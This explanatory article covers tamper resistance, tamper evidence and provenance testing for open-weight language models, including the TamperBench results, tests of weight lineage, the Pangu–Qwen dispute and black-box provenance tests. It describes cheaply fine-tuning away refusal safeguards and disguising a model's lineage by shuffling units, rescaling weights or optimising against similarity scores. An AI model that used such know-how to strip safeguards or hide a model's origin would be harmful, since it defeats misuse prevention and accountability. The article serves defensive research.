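# Tamper Evidence and Attribution for Open Model Weights

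## Why detecting removed safeguards is proposed in place of preventing removal

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computer, study it and change it. Tamper evidence means that removing the model's safety training leaves a trace others can find later. Attribution means following that trace to the model the altered copy came from or to the person who altered it. The main argument for both is that attempts to prevent the removal have gone badly.

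A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers and sells access. It can check who its customers are, filter what they send and receive, and cut off those who break the rules. It can also go back to a previous version of the model, as OpenAI did when outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written. OpenAI can't take those copies back, and nobody supervises what people do with them on their own machines.

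Safeguards here are the parts of a model's training that make it refuse harmful requests or leave it unable to help with them. Developers often ship separate filters alongside a model, but these are extra programs that anyone running the model can leave off. Safeguards trained into the weights come with the download, but anyone who has the weights can weaken refusal by training the model further or editing it directly. People have published thousands of models modified in this way, often labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated".

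Most changes to open models are innocent, and a few kinds are common. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal contracts or customer emails. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Quantization stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and pruning deletes weights that contribute little. Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, so that the student can imitate the teacher without containing any of its weights. Any detection method has to handle all of these changes, since both harmless models and models stripped of their safeguards may have gone through several of them.

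### How far tamper resistance has got

Tamper resistance is the property that a safeguard is costly or impossible to remove. In 2024 it looked within reach. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented a method, TAR (for Tampering Attack Resistance), that rehearses the attack during training. The procedure starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, simulates someone fine-tuning the safeguard away, measures how far the simulated attack got, and adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would do worse. Written out, it looks for weights θ that minimise

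λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

The first term averages, over many simulated attacks, a loss that is low when the safeguard survives. The second is low when the model keeps its general abilities, and the two λs set the balance between the terms. Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result against 28 attackers and reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one round of updates to the weights). They called tamper resistance "a tractable problem". They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, reasoning that anyone able to spend a large part of the original training cost could build a new model without safeguards.

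Numbers of that size have not held up when people other than a defence's inventors ran the attacks. In a review of the literature, Casper and colleagues put the best result in such tests at several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. They note that standard safety training and "unlearning" (training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge) have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. Step counts also make defences look stronger than they are, because even when a model resists thousands of steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 training examples.

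*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) aims to replace these scattered results with a common test. The study applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters, including five variants of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a published defence built in. For each pairing of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful while lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. This limit excluded badly damaged models, which may comply with every request but give useless answers. Harmfulness was scored from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers to dangerous requests were.

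Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended. But the TAR version scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, against roughly 0.45 for the undefended model, and answers in the wrong format explained less than half of the gap. Size does not seem to help either. In smaller trials, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.86 and a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.93.

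Resistance may still hinder a weak attacker. Hossain and colleagues also ran a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples, and against it a tuned version of a defence named Booster cut the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.56 to 0.07. They tested only safeguards based on refusal. A different approach, leaving dangerous material out of the training data, has done better. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, cites an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning the subject later than training applied afterwards did.

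According to Casper and colleagues, the approach seems to suit whole fields of science but not simple dispositions such as refusal, which is what most stripped models have lost. A model that never learned a subject can also answer questions about it if the user supplies a textbook in the prompt.

A user can get around a safeguard without training the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that safeguards designed against harmful fine-tuning remain brittle when a user manipulates only the prompt or the model's internal state as it runs. These attacks are a problem for detection as well as prevention, because comparing the weights on disk with the original can't reveal an attack that leaves them unchanged.

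### What a seal does and a lock does not

Makers of security hardware have long distinguished tamper evidence from tamper resistance. The US standards agency NIST sets requirements for cryptographic modules, the devices and programs that hold encryption keys, in its FIPS 140 standard. The current version, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), ranks modules on four levels of increasing security. The characteristic physical requirement at Level 2 is tamper evidence. The previous version, reproduced by the encrypted-drive maker DataLocker, gives coatings and seals as examples, with pick-resistant locks as an alternative. According to the testing laboratory atsec's summary of the current requirements (2019), a Level 3 module needs a strong enclosure or coating and must detect and respond to the opening of its covers and doors. A typical response is to erase the keys.

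A tamper-evident seal makes it hard to break in secretly, though it does not keep anyone out. An owner who finds the seal torn knows to stop trusting the keys it protected. NIST's glossary entry for *protective technologies* lists detecting, delaying and deterring as the purposes of such features. In AI, tamper evidence means that removing a safeguard leaves a trace someone can detect later, whether or not the removal was easy.

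NIST also says the purpose of a security system is to make "the cost of any attack greater than the possible payoff". By that standard, a safeguard that costs tens of dollars to remove protects against very little. Tamper evidence would not change that price, but it would add an expected penalty, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the size of the punishment.

Open models differ from sealed hardware in two ways. The owner of a sealed device can inspect it, but the developer of an open model can't examine a copy on someone else's computer until that copy or its output becomes public. Unlike with a physical seal, though, the exact original remains available, so anyone who obtains a suspect file can compare the two number by number.

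### Four questions that tracing runs together

"Tracing" a model covers at least four separate questions, which require different kinds of access.

- *Which model is this?* Model attribution looks for the source model from which a suspect derives. White-box access, meaning sight of the weights, permits the most direct comparison. With black-box access, meaning only the ability to send prompts and read the answers, the examiner has to infer descent from behaviour. That is the usual position when a suspect model runs behind somebody's website.
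- *Has someone removed its safeguard?* Black-box access is enough to see whether a model answers harmful requests, but not to show that it ever refused them. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness in the tests by Hossain and colleagues before any tampering. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised scores, with no ill intent on anyone's part. Showing removal therefore takes a comparison with the source model, and showing that it was deliberate takes something more.
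- *Who did it?* Ordinary weights carry no name, so even full white-box access does not settle personal attribution. The answer has to come from a link to a person: the account that uploaded the file, a download log, a digital signature, or a mark that the developer put into one recipient's copy.
- *Did this text come from it?* Here the examiner may have nothing but the text. A text watermark, which is a statistical pattern in word choices, needs only the text and a secret key. The usual way of adding one, however, works through the program that picks each word and not through the weights, and a user running their own copy can switch it off.

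Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Proof that a file derives from Llama does not show whether the model still refuses any requests, and even a perfect record of who uploaded the file does not show who used it.

Many of the methods use a statistical test, which starts from a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the examiner hopes to rule out. For a lineage test, the null hypothesis is that the two models came from independent training runs. For a text watermark, it is that the text has no connection with the key. The test produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true. An examiner who declares a match whenever the p-value is below 0.01 accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, which means wrongly flagging about one in a hundred unrelated models or texts.

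A 1% false-match rate may be tolerable for a single suspect model with other evidence against it, but it makes a sweep of many models unworkable. Casper and colleagues estimate that tracing which models descend from which on the hosting platform Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. At a 1% rate, every million comparisons between unrelated models would yield around 10,000 false matches. A p-value of 0.01 also does not mean a 99% probability that two models are related. If nearly all the models tested are unrelated to the original, most of the matches can be false even when the test works as designed.

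### Substitute or layer

One argument for relying on tamper evidence instead of prevention is that a person who wants to remove a model's safeguards needs only one attack that works, and the searches in TamperBench found one for every model. A trace does not depend on the safeguard surviving, so developers could assume that safeguards will be removed and focus on detecting the removal. Detection helps only if the altered model, or its output, reaches someone who can test it and act on the result. Neither may happen if a person removes the safeguards and uses the model privately at home.

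Two large expert statements fall well short of proposing that detection replace prevention. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues accept that prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public, and they recommend combining several measures: testing for worst-case misuse before release, careful filtering of training data, better unlearning, tools to trace harmful models, and preparing society for the misuse that still occurs. They grant that adversaries can circumvent the tracing tools but think the tools are informative in many cases. They compare marks on AI-generated content to fingerprints, which forensic scientists find useful even though a criminal can avoid leaving them.

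The International AI Safety Report treats provenance, its term for tracking where models and content come from, as part of defence in depth. Bengio and colleagues describe a series of imperfect layers: training, filters and monitors around the deployed product, monitoring after deployment (which includes provenance), and society's ability to absorb harm. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can discard the product's filters and monitors, which leaves training, with the weaknesses described above, and the layers that come after release. So even as one layer among several, tracing matters more for open models than for closed ones.

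Detection also has drawbacks. According to the same report, people can strip or forge provenance signals with fairly simple processing, and overly broad tracking could become surveillance of legitimate research.

The layered position seems better supported, mainly because the measures work against different people. A modest defence may delay someone careless, while a trace is most useful against someone who publishes a modified model. Neither does much against a capable person working in private, so protection then depends on what the model never learned and on defences elsewhere in society. Casper and colleagues also expect substantial improvement only from combining methods, though none of the prominent open-weight developers whose documentation they examined reported using provenance techniques.

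## Comparing weights to tell whether one model derives from another

The simplest ways of comparing a suspect model's weights with those of its possible source often can't show whether one derives from the other. A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, changes completely when a single weight changes, so it identifies only exact copies. The overall distance between the two sets of weights is also unreliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. The paper's own tests rely on the order of a model's hidden units, which fine-tuning barely changes.

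### Why a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's hidden units

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. Each block contains a layer of hidden units, and each unit responds to some pattern in the signal passing through the model and adds a contribution of its own. Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 blocks with 11,008 hidden units in each. In models of this design the layer computes

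D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here x is the incoming signal, a list of 4,096 numbers, and G, U and D (for "gate", "up" and "down") are matrices of weights. σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Unit 5 consists of row 5 of G, row 5 of U and column 5 of D. Swapping units 5 and 900 in all three matrices leaves the output the same, because the layer only adds up the units' contributions.

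Training begins with random weights, so the role each unit ends up with depends partly on chance. Two developers who train the same design on the same text might each get a unit that responds to dates, but it could be unit 5 in one model and unit 900 in the other. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that are already trained, so if unit 5 responded to dates before, it normally still will afterwards.

Zhang and Goldstein explain why the units don't drift in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025). Training moves the weights in directions that reduce the model's error. Rearranging the units leaves the error unchanged, so training doesn't push the weights towards a rearrangement. The argument strictly holds only for idealised training methods, and the commonly used AdamW isn't quite one of them. In practice, Zhang and Goldstein could still match models to their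 parents after further training on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

### An exact test of independence

Zhu and colleagues count two models, A and B, as independent if they started training from separate random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other. Their test has four steps.

1. Choose any measure of similarity between two sets of weights and compute it for A and B.
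2. Make a copy of A with its hidden units in a random new order. The copy gives the same outputs as A.
3. Compute the similarity between the copy and B, and repeat with fresh shuffles until there are T copies.
4. Count how many of the T + 1 versions of A, including the real one, are at least as similar to B as the real one is. Divided by T + 1, that count is the p-value.

If A and B are independent, the order of A's units is one of many that chance could have produced. If the random starting weights had been shuffled the same way, training would have produced the shuffled copy. The real A is therefore equally likely to take any rank among its copies. With 99 copies, it ranks first by chance one time in a hundred, which is what a p-value of 0.01 should mean. If B derives from A, the real A should rank above every copy, because only the real A has its units in the same places as B.

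This reasoning assumes that A's random starting weights are drawn the same way at every position and that its training method treats all positions alike. Standard training methods meet this condition, but one that set each unit's learning rate according to its position would not. Because both assumptions concern only A, a developer who knows how it trained A can run the test in a dispute without trusting anything the maker of B says.

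With 99 copies, this test's p-value can't fall below 0.01, and getting down to one in a million would take about a million comparisons between models with billions of weights. Zhu and colleagues therefore devised a faster version that needs no copies. For every hidden unit in A, the examiner measures how similar its row of weights is in direction to each unit's row in B, and then finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. If B derives from A, most units should pair with the unit in the same position, such as unit 5 with unit 5, whereas the pairing is random if the models are independent.

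Spearman's rank correlation measures how far the pairing preserves the original order:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the number of places between unit i and its partner. Perfect agreement gives 1 and a random shuffle gives something close to 0. Statisticians know how r varies among random shuffles, so the examiner can convert it into a second number,

t = r √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

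and look up the p-value in the standard t-distribution.

Large models have so many units that even a weak trace of the parent's order is decisive. In one block of Llama-2-7B, where h = 11,008, a correlation of r = 0.1 would be faint, roughly what would appear if one unit in ten paired with its true counterpart and the rest paired at random. It would still give t = 0.1 × √(11,006 / 0.99), or about 10.5, and a p-value below 10⁻²⁵. With only 100 units, the same correlation would give a t of about 1, which chance alone would match or beat about one time in six.

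That result covers one of the model's 32 blocks. Since anyone can shuffle the units in one block without affecting the others, each block gives a separate p-value. Fisher's method, a standard technique, combines them into one p-value for the whole model.

### What the exact test found

Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 public models that share the Llama-7B design and have documented histories. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related. For all 69, the hidden-unit test gave a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that standard computer arithmetic handles. For the 141 unrelated pairs, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected. The p-value for Llama 2 and the first Llama, an earlier model from the same company, was 0.60.

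The hardest related model to match with its ancestor was probably Llemma, a mathematics model derived from Llama 2 through a programming model, CodeLlama. Its further training used 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. A stripped model fine-tuned for only a few minutes should be much easier to match with its parent.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether two separately trained models would look related just because they share a training recipe. They trained two copies of OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter design, on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They applied four tests at each of four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable among so many.

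Comparing the models' outputs worked much worse. Zhu and colleagues also measured how much each pair's next-token probabilities differed. By that measure, CodeLlama was further from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models were.

The tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama-2-70B. When Zhu and colleagues compared the two, the p-value was again below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, while two other models of the same design gave 0.57 and 0.54. Such a result shows only that two models share ancestry. It would look the same if Llama 2 descended from Miqu, or if both descended from a third model. The dates help establish the direction of descent, since Llama 2 was public before Miqu leaked.

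### When someone reorders the units

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also shuffle its hidden units without making it work any worse. After a shuffle, unit 5's counterpart may be at position 900, so the exact test returns the sort of p-value it gives for independent models. Shuffling can hide a real relationship, but it can't make an independent model look related, because the test's guarantee against false matches holds no matter what anyone did to B.

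The second test from Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by using both of each unit's rows of weights, one in G and one in U. Someone who shuffles the units has to move both rows together or the model's output changes, though Zhu and colleagues have only conjectured, not proved, that this is always so. The examiner runs the same text through both models and records every unit's gate value and up value. The examiner then pairs A's units with B's twice, once using only the gate values and once using only the up values. If B derives from A, both pairings should recover the same shuffle, whatever it was, and so agree. If the models are unrelated, the two pairings are uncorrelated. This test therefore measures the Spearman correlation between the two pairings, rather than between one pairing and the original order.

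The resulting number is no longer guaranteed by a theorem to be a true p-value. It did behave like one on the 141 unrelated pairs, where it spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it was vanishingly small for all 69 related pairs. That is reassuring for a threshold such as 0.05. But 141 pairs drawn from only 21 models are too few to show how often unrelated models would fall below one in a million, and a serious accusation might depend on a figure that small.

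Zhu and colleagues also tried a cruder disguise. They took Vicuna-7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2, removed one of its 32 hidden-unit layers, trained a replacement from scratch to imitate it, and repeated this for every layer. Each replacement still matched the corresponding Llama 2 layer. The weakest match, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁶, was for a replacement that had imitated the removed layer badly.

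This test also works on models of different sizes and can locate the parts that two models share, because it realigns the units first. Meta had said that it made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues matched each of the smaller model's 28 blocks to a block in the larger one. Blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, which suggests that Meta dropped every sixth block, starting with block 11.

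### Signatures that ignore the order

Another approach is to compute a quantity from the weights that does not change when the units are rearranged. HuRef (Zeng et al., 2024), an early example for language models, multiplies certain weight matrices together so that a rearrangement of one cancels the matching rearrangement of the next, then compares the two models' products. Zhang and Goldstein found that HuRef detected 94.3% of related pairs in LeaFBench, a set of model pairs for testing such methods, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

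Zhu and colleagues have since defeated HuRef by replacing the model's normalisation weights, which rescale the signal between layers, and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to compensate. This changed the products that HuRef compares without changing the model's outputs. HuRef also can't compare models that have different numbers of layers.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, extend the cancelling idea. For each block, they multiply the matrix leading out of the hidden units by the matrix leading into them, M = W_out W_in. Shuffling the hidden units by a permutation P turns W_in into P W_in and W_out into W_out Pᵀ, but M stays the same because PᵀP is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere).

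M alone is misleading, however, because training gives unrelated models a similar component along the identity matrix. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it, keeping

E = M − (tr(M)/d) I

where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries, d is the width of the signal and I is the identity matrix. In tests on small models this cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015. The final score is the average similarity of the remainders E over all blocks. It is close to 1 for close relatives and close to 0 for strangers.

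The main language-model test used models of about 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Quantized copies scored 0.999 on average and fine-tuned ones 0.980. The lowest-scoring descendant, which had 70% of its weights deleted, scored 0.855. No independent or distilled model scored above 0.004.

Thakur and Khoury then compared Llama-2-7B with ten public models. Its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna scored 0.996, but CodeLlama, after its long further training, scored only 0.336. The seven unrelated models all scored close to zero. According to the study's text, all seven scored below 0.00005, but its table lists 0.0004 for OpenLLaMA-7B, which is still far below CodeLlama's score.

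The separation is clean, but the sample is small. Thakur and Khoury call two models related when their score exceeds the highest score among models known to be independent. With n independent models for comparison, that rule can't give a p-value below 1/(n + 1), which is 0.125 for seven models. The method also works only for models with the same depth and width.

A determined adversary may also be able to defeat the comparison. In an experiment on small networks, Thakur and Khoury adjusted a model's weights to lower its score while preserving its performance as far as possible. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model raised the error by only 1.5%, and pushing it reliably below that level raised the error by 12%. It is unknown whether the error would rise by a similar amount in a large language model. If it did, someone who wanted to avoid being caught could probably tolerate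 the increase.

Zhang and Goldstein offer real p-values together with resistance to shuffling. Their method begins with the embedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for each token in a model's vocabulary. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's matrix onto the other's, and then the plain reordering P closest to that rotation. For related models the two nearly coincide. An upper limit on the p-value is

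d! · exp(−s²/2)

where d is the number of columns in the matrix and s measures the agreement between the rotation and P, with a maximum of d. The factor d! is the number of possible orderings, and it corrects for having searched through all of them. With 4,096 columns the formula gives a p-value below 1 once s passes about 245, only 6% of the maximum, and beyond that point it falls extremely fast.

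If the models split text into tokens differently, the examiner can still compare them using the tokens they share, such as ordinary short words. This method made no errors on LeaFBench. Zhang and Goldstein concede that some combinations of disguises could still evade detection.

### From pairs to family trees

None of these tests shows which of two related models came first. Better records would show this, but Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face lacked information about their origin. They tried instead to work out the whole family tree from the weights.

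Horwitz and colleagues first measure the distance between each pair of models. Raw distance is a poor guide to whether two models are related, but it works well for judging how closely models within one family are related. In a test tree of 21 models, it had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of parent-to-child steps between two models. To decide which model is the parent, they use kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a set of numbers contains more extreme values. They observed that extreme weights become more common during general training and less common during fine-tuning on a narrow task, so when two models are linked by fine-tuning, the one with higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then looks for the tree that best fits the distances and parent-child directions.

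The method got between 83% and 100% of the links right, including their direction, in four collections of 105 image-recognition models each. It got 79% right in a deeper tree of 121 models. On five public versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it made one mistake, listing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when the two are siblings.

The evidence for which model derives from the other is weaker. An examiner must already know whether general training or fine-tuning connects the two models, because the rule for one is the reverse of the rule for the other. Horwitz and colleagues had to reverse the rule for Stable Diffusion, where each version was a broader model than the last. Someone who wanted to pass off a copy as the original could presumably add a few extreme weights. Dated releases are better evidence than kurtosis of which model came first.

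Merged models don't fit in a tree because they have two or more parents. Horwitz and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in identifying both parents but leave the full problem open. Thakur and Khoury blended small networks in varying proportions and found that their score rose with the reference model's share, so it can reveal partial descent. But people often merge fine-tunes of the same base model. The merge, its parents and the base are then all related, and a test that only classifies pairs as related or unrelated gives the same result for every pair.

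The number of comparisons is another obstacle. Hugging Face had over a million models when Horwitz and colleagues wrote, and a million models make about 500 billion pairs. Thakur and Khoury needed 5 milliseconds per pair for their 30-million-parameter models. At that speed, one graphics processor would take nearly 80 years to compare every pair, and typical language models are hundreds of times larger. Sorting models by architecture first, or comparing each one only with the well-known base models, would greatly reduce the work, but false matches would still be a problem across a whole site.

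### The Pangu dispute

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by its competitor Alibaba. In upcycling, a developer turns an ordinary model into a larger "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parts for each token, and then trains it further.

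*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) uses a much simpler comparison than the tests above. Every layer of a transformer has four matrices that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates tokens to one another. The method computes the standard deviation of the weights in each matrix. For each type of matrix, the values from the first layer to the last form a curve, and the method correlates one model's curves with another's. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models in the study fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

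According to TMTPost (2025), the accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the accusation on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", and reports its claim that the model had its own important innovations. Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said the developers had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. That would explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse a program for running models without reusing anyone's weights. The Decoder reported that the accusation later disappeared from GitHub, though an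 archived copy survives.

The match gave good reason to investigate. The curves for two models from rival companies nearly coincided, and Yoon and colleagues found similarly close curves in cases of admitted descent, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from a smaller Qwen. Their method also did better than HuRef on LeaFBench, where Zhang and Goldstein found that it identified 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

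But it did not establish that Huawei had copied any weights. The method yields one number per layer for each type of matrix, so each correlation depends on a few dozen points, whereas the hidden-unit test uses thousands in every block. The curves are also fairly smooth, and smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Most importantly, the paper doesn't establish how often separately trained models reach a correlation as high as 0.927. Its examples of admitted descent show only that related models score high. Correlations within the Qwen family alone ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

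*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) makes this concern more serious. It applied the same method to pairs of models with entirely separate origins and to pairs of different sizes from the same series, which share a design and training process but not starting weights. The scores of the two groups overlapped substantially, so a high score does not necessarily mean that one model inherited weights from the other. A similar design and training process might explain some of the resemblance between Pangu and Qwen, although Huawei and Alibaba would have had to arrive at them separately.

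Because both companies published their weights, outsiders can run stronger tests. Zhang and Goldstein designed theirs to cover upcycled models and changes of tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and Pangu's tokenizer differs from Qwen's. An extremely small p-value would rule out coincidence and similar training as explanations. A large one would be evidence in Huawei's favour but would not fully clear the company, because some ways of disguising a copied model can escape the method.

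## Testing a model's origin when only its answers can be seen

Someone who removes an open model's safeguards may offer it only through a website or an API, which lets programs send prompts and receive answers. Researchers trying to trace such a model from its answers have relied mainly on two effects. A fine-tuned model often continues a sentence with the same word as its parent, and it gives slightly higher probability to text from late in its parent's training than to text from early on.

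### Agreement on the next word

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built a test on the first effect. The examiner collects unfinished sentences of five to twenty words, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". Each should leave several plausible next words, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" in the same way. The examiner sends T of these prompts to the suspect model g and the possible parent f, notes each model's most likely next token, and computes the agreement rate

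μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the two tokens match on prompt xⱼ and 0 if they don't.

A high agreement rate doesn't establish parentage by itself, because separately trained models can also agree often. In one of the study's collections, such models agreed on 33% of prompts on average, but the medium and large versions of GPT-2 agreed on 64%. The examiner therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which have a similar purpose to the possible parent, f, but are clearly not ancestors of the suspect. To count as the parent, f must agree with the suspect more often than every control does, by more than chance would explain. A z-test, the standard way to compare two proportions, gives a p-value for each control. The Holm-Bonferroni correction then tightens the thresholds to keep the chance of any false positive across all the comparisons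 below 5%.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 48% of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 41%, 36% and 33%. The closest control is the hardest to beat:

z = (0.48 − 0.41) / √(2 × 0.445 × 0.555 / 1,000) ≈ 3.1

Here 0.445 is the average of the two rates and 0.555 is one minus that. The p-value is about 0.0008. The corrected thresholds for the three p-values, from smallest to largest, are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. All three pass, so the result counts as a match. With only 100 prompts, the same percentages would give a z of about 1 and a p-value of 0.16, which is little evidence of a match.

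Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections from Hugging Face. Bench-A has 10 popular models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and 100 fine-tunes of them. Bench-B has 57 smaller models, 383 derivatives and 148 models with no known parent. The examiner did not know the parent in advance, so the test picked the model that agreed most with the suspect and compared it with all the others. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct (precision). It identified the parents of 89% of the derivatives in Bench-A and 82% in Bench-B (recall).

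Increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall on Bench-B from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. More prompts can lower precision because they make small leads statistically significant. For example, if the possible parent leads the closest control by 43% to 41%, the p-value is 0.18 with 1,000 prompts but 0.002 with 10,000. The lead is real, but similar training data could easily produce it even if the tested model did not descend from the possible parent.

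Precision came close to 100% when the examiner named one possible parent beforehand. But the wrong parents in that experiment were chosen at random, and a real dispute is more likely to involve two models that resemble each other.

### Choosing the control models

The test's reliability depends on its controls. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision dropped to 55% on Bench-A and below 10% on Bench-B, which includes specialised models for subjects such as medicine and programming. Two medical models may agree often because both are medical, and comparing them with general-purpose controls won't show this.

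Even well-chosen general models can fail as controls. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied the agreement test to Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-1.4B-deduped, two research models trained separately on the same collection of text, with duplicates removed for the second. The two models agreed on 79.8% of prompts. The closest of the ten Bench-A control models agreed with Pythia-1.4B on 64.5%, so the test wrongly declared a match (p ≈ 0.00001). An actual fine-tune of Pythia-1.4B agreed with it on only 77.1%.

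The prompts in this experiment came from the Pythia models' training data, which may have raised the models' agreement with each other. Still, more prompts would not have corrected the mistake, because the p-value concerns whether one model is closer to the suspect than the controls are, and Pythia's near-twin was closer. The right control would have been a third model trained on the same text, which no outsider has for most commercial models.

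*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests whether the closest model in a pool of candidates stands out from the rest, without needing a separate set of controls. If so, the method adds that model to a list of likely ancestors and repeats the test on those remaining, so it can find several ancestors of one model. When a pool of 50 contained two true ancestors, it found both 96% of the time, with an average of 2.1 models on the list. This took tens of thousands of prompts, and the models had at most 3 billion parameters. The formal guarantee limits the chance of missing an ancestor, given enough prompts, but a model from the same family that merely resembles the suspect can still end up on the list.

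### The order of the training data as a key

Kuditipudi and colleagues' own test avoids this weakness by using the order in which a model receives its training documents. Developers normally shuffle the documents at random, so two separate training runs don't share an order. Models remember recent documents a little better than earlier ones, whose traces fade without disappearing. If a suspect model's memory of the documents follows the order of a particular training run, the model almost certainly derives from that run. The memory of a model trained separately shouldn't follow that order, even if the model learned from exactly the same documents.

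The developer takes a random sample of passages from its training data and looks up the position tᵢ of each passage xᵢ in the training order. It then asks the suspect model B how probable each passage is, and computes

φ = ρ( log[B(xᵢ) / R(xᵢ)], tᵢ )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which the comparison of hidden units also used. R is the probability that an unrelated reference model gives the same passage. Dividing by it removes much of the variation that comes from some passages being easier to predict for any model.

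The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 passages gives a t-value of about 1, which often occurs by chance. The same correlation over a million passages gives a t-value of 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²².

A poor choice of reference model mostly makes the test less sensitive. In a trial with 20 million tokens from Pythia-6.9B-deduped, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference, 0.008 with Llama-3-8B as the reference, and 8 × 10⁻²⁰ with the separately trained Pythia-6.9B. The guarantee against false matches holds in each case, provided the reference is independent of the developer's run.

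This test worked on the models for which the agreement test had given misleading results. Against the training order of Pythia-1.4B, the p-value was 0.96 for the deduplicated model and 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the genuine fine-tune. The test also revealed an apparent labelling error. Contrary to its documentation, Pythia-2.8B-deduped, a popular research model, matched the training order of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

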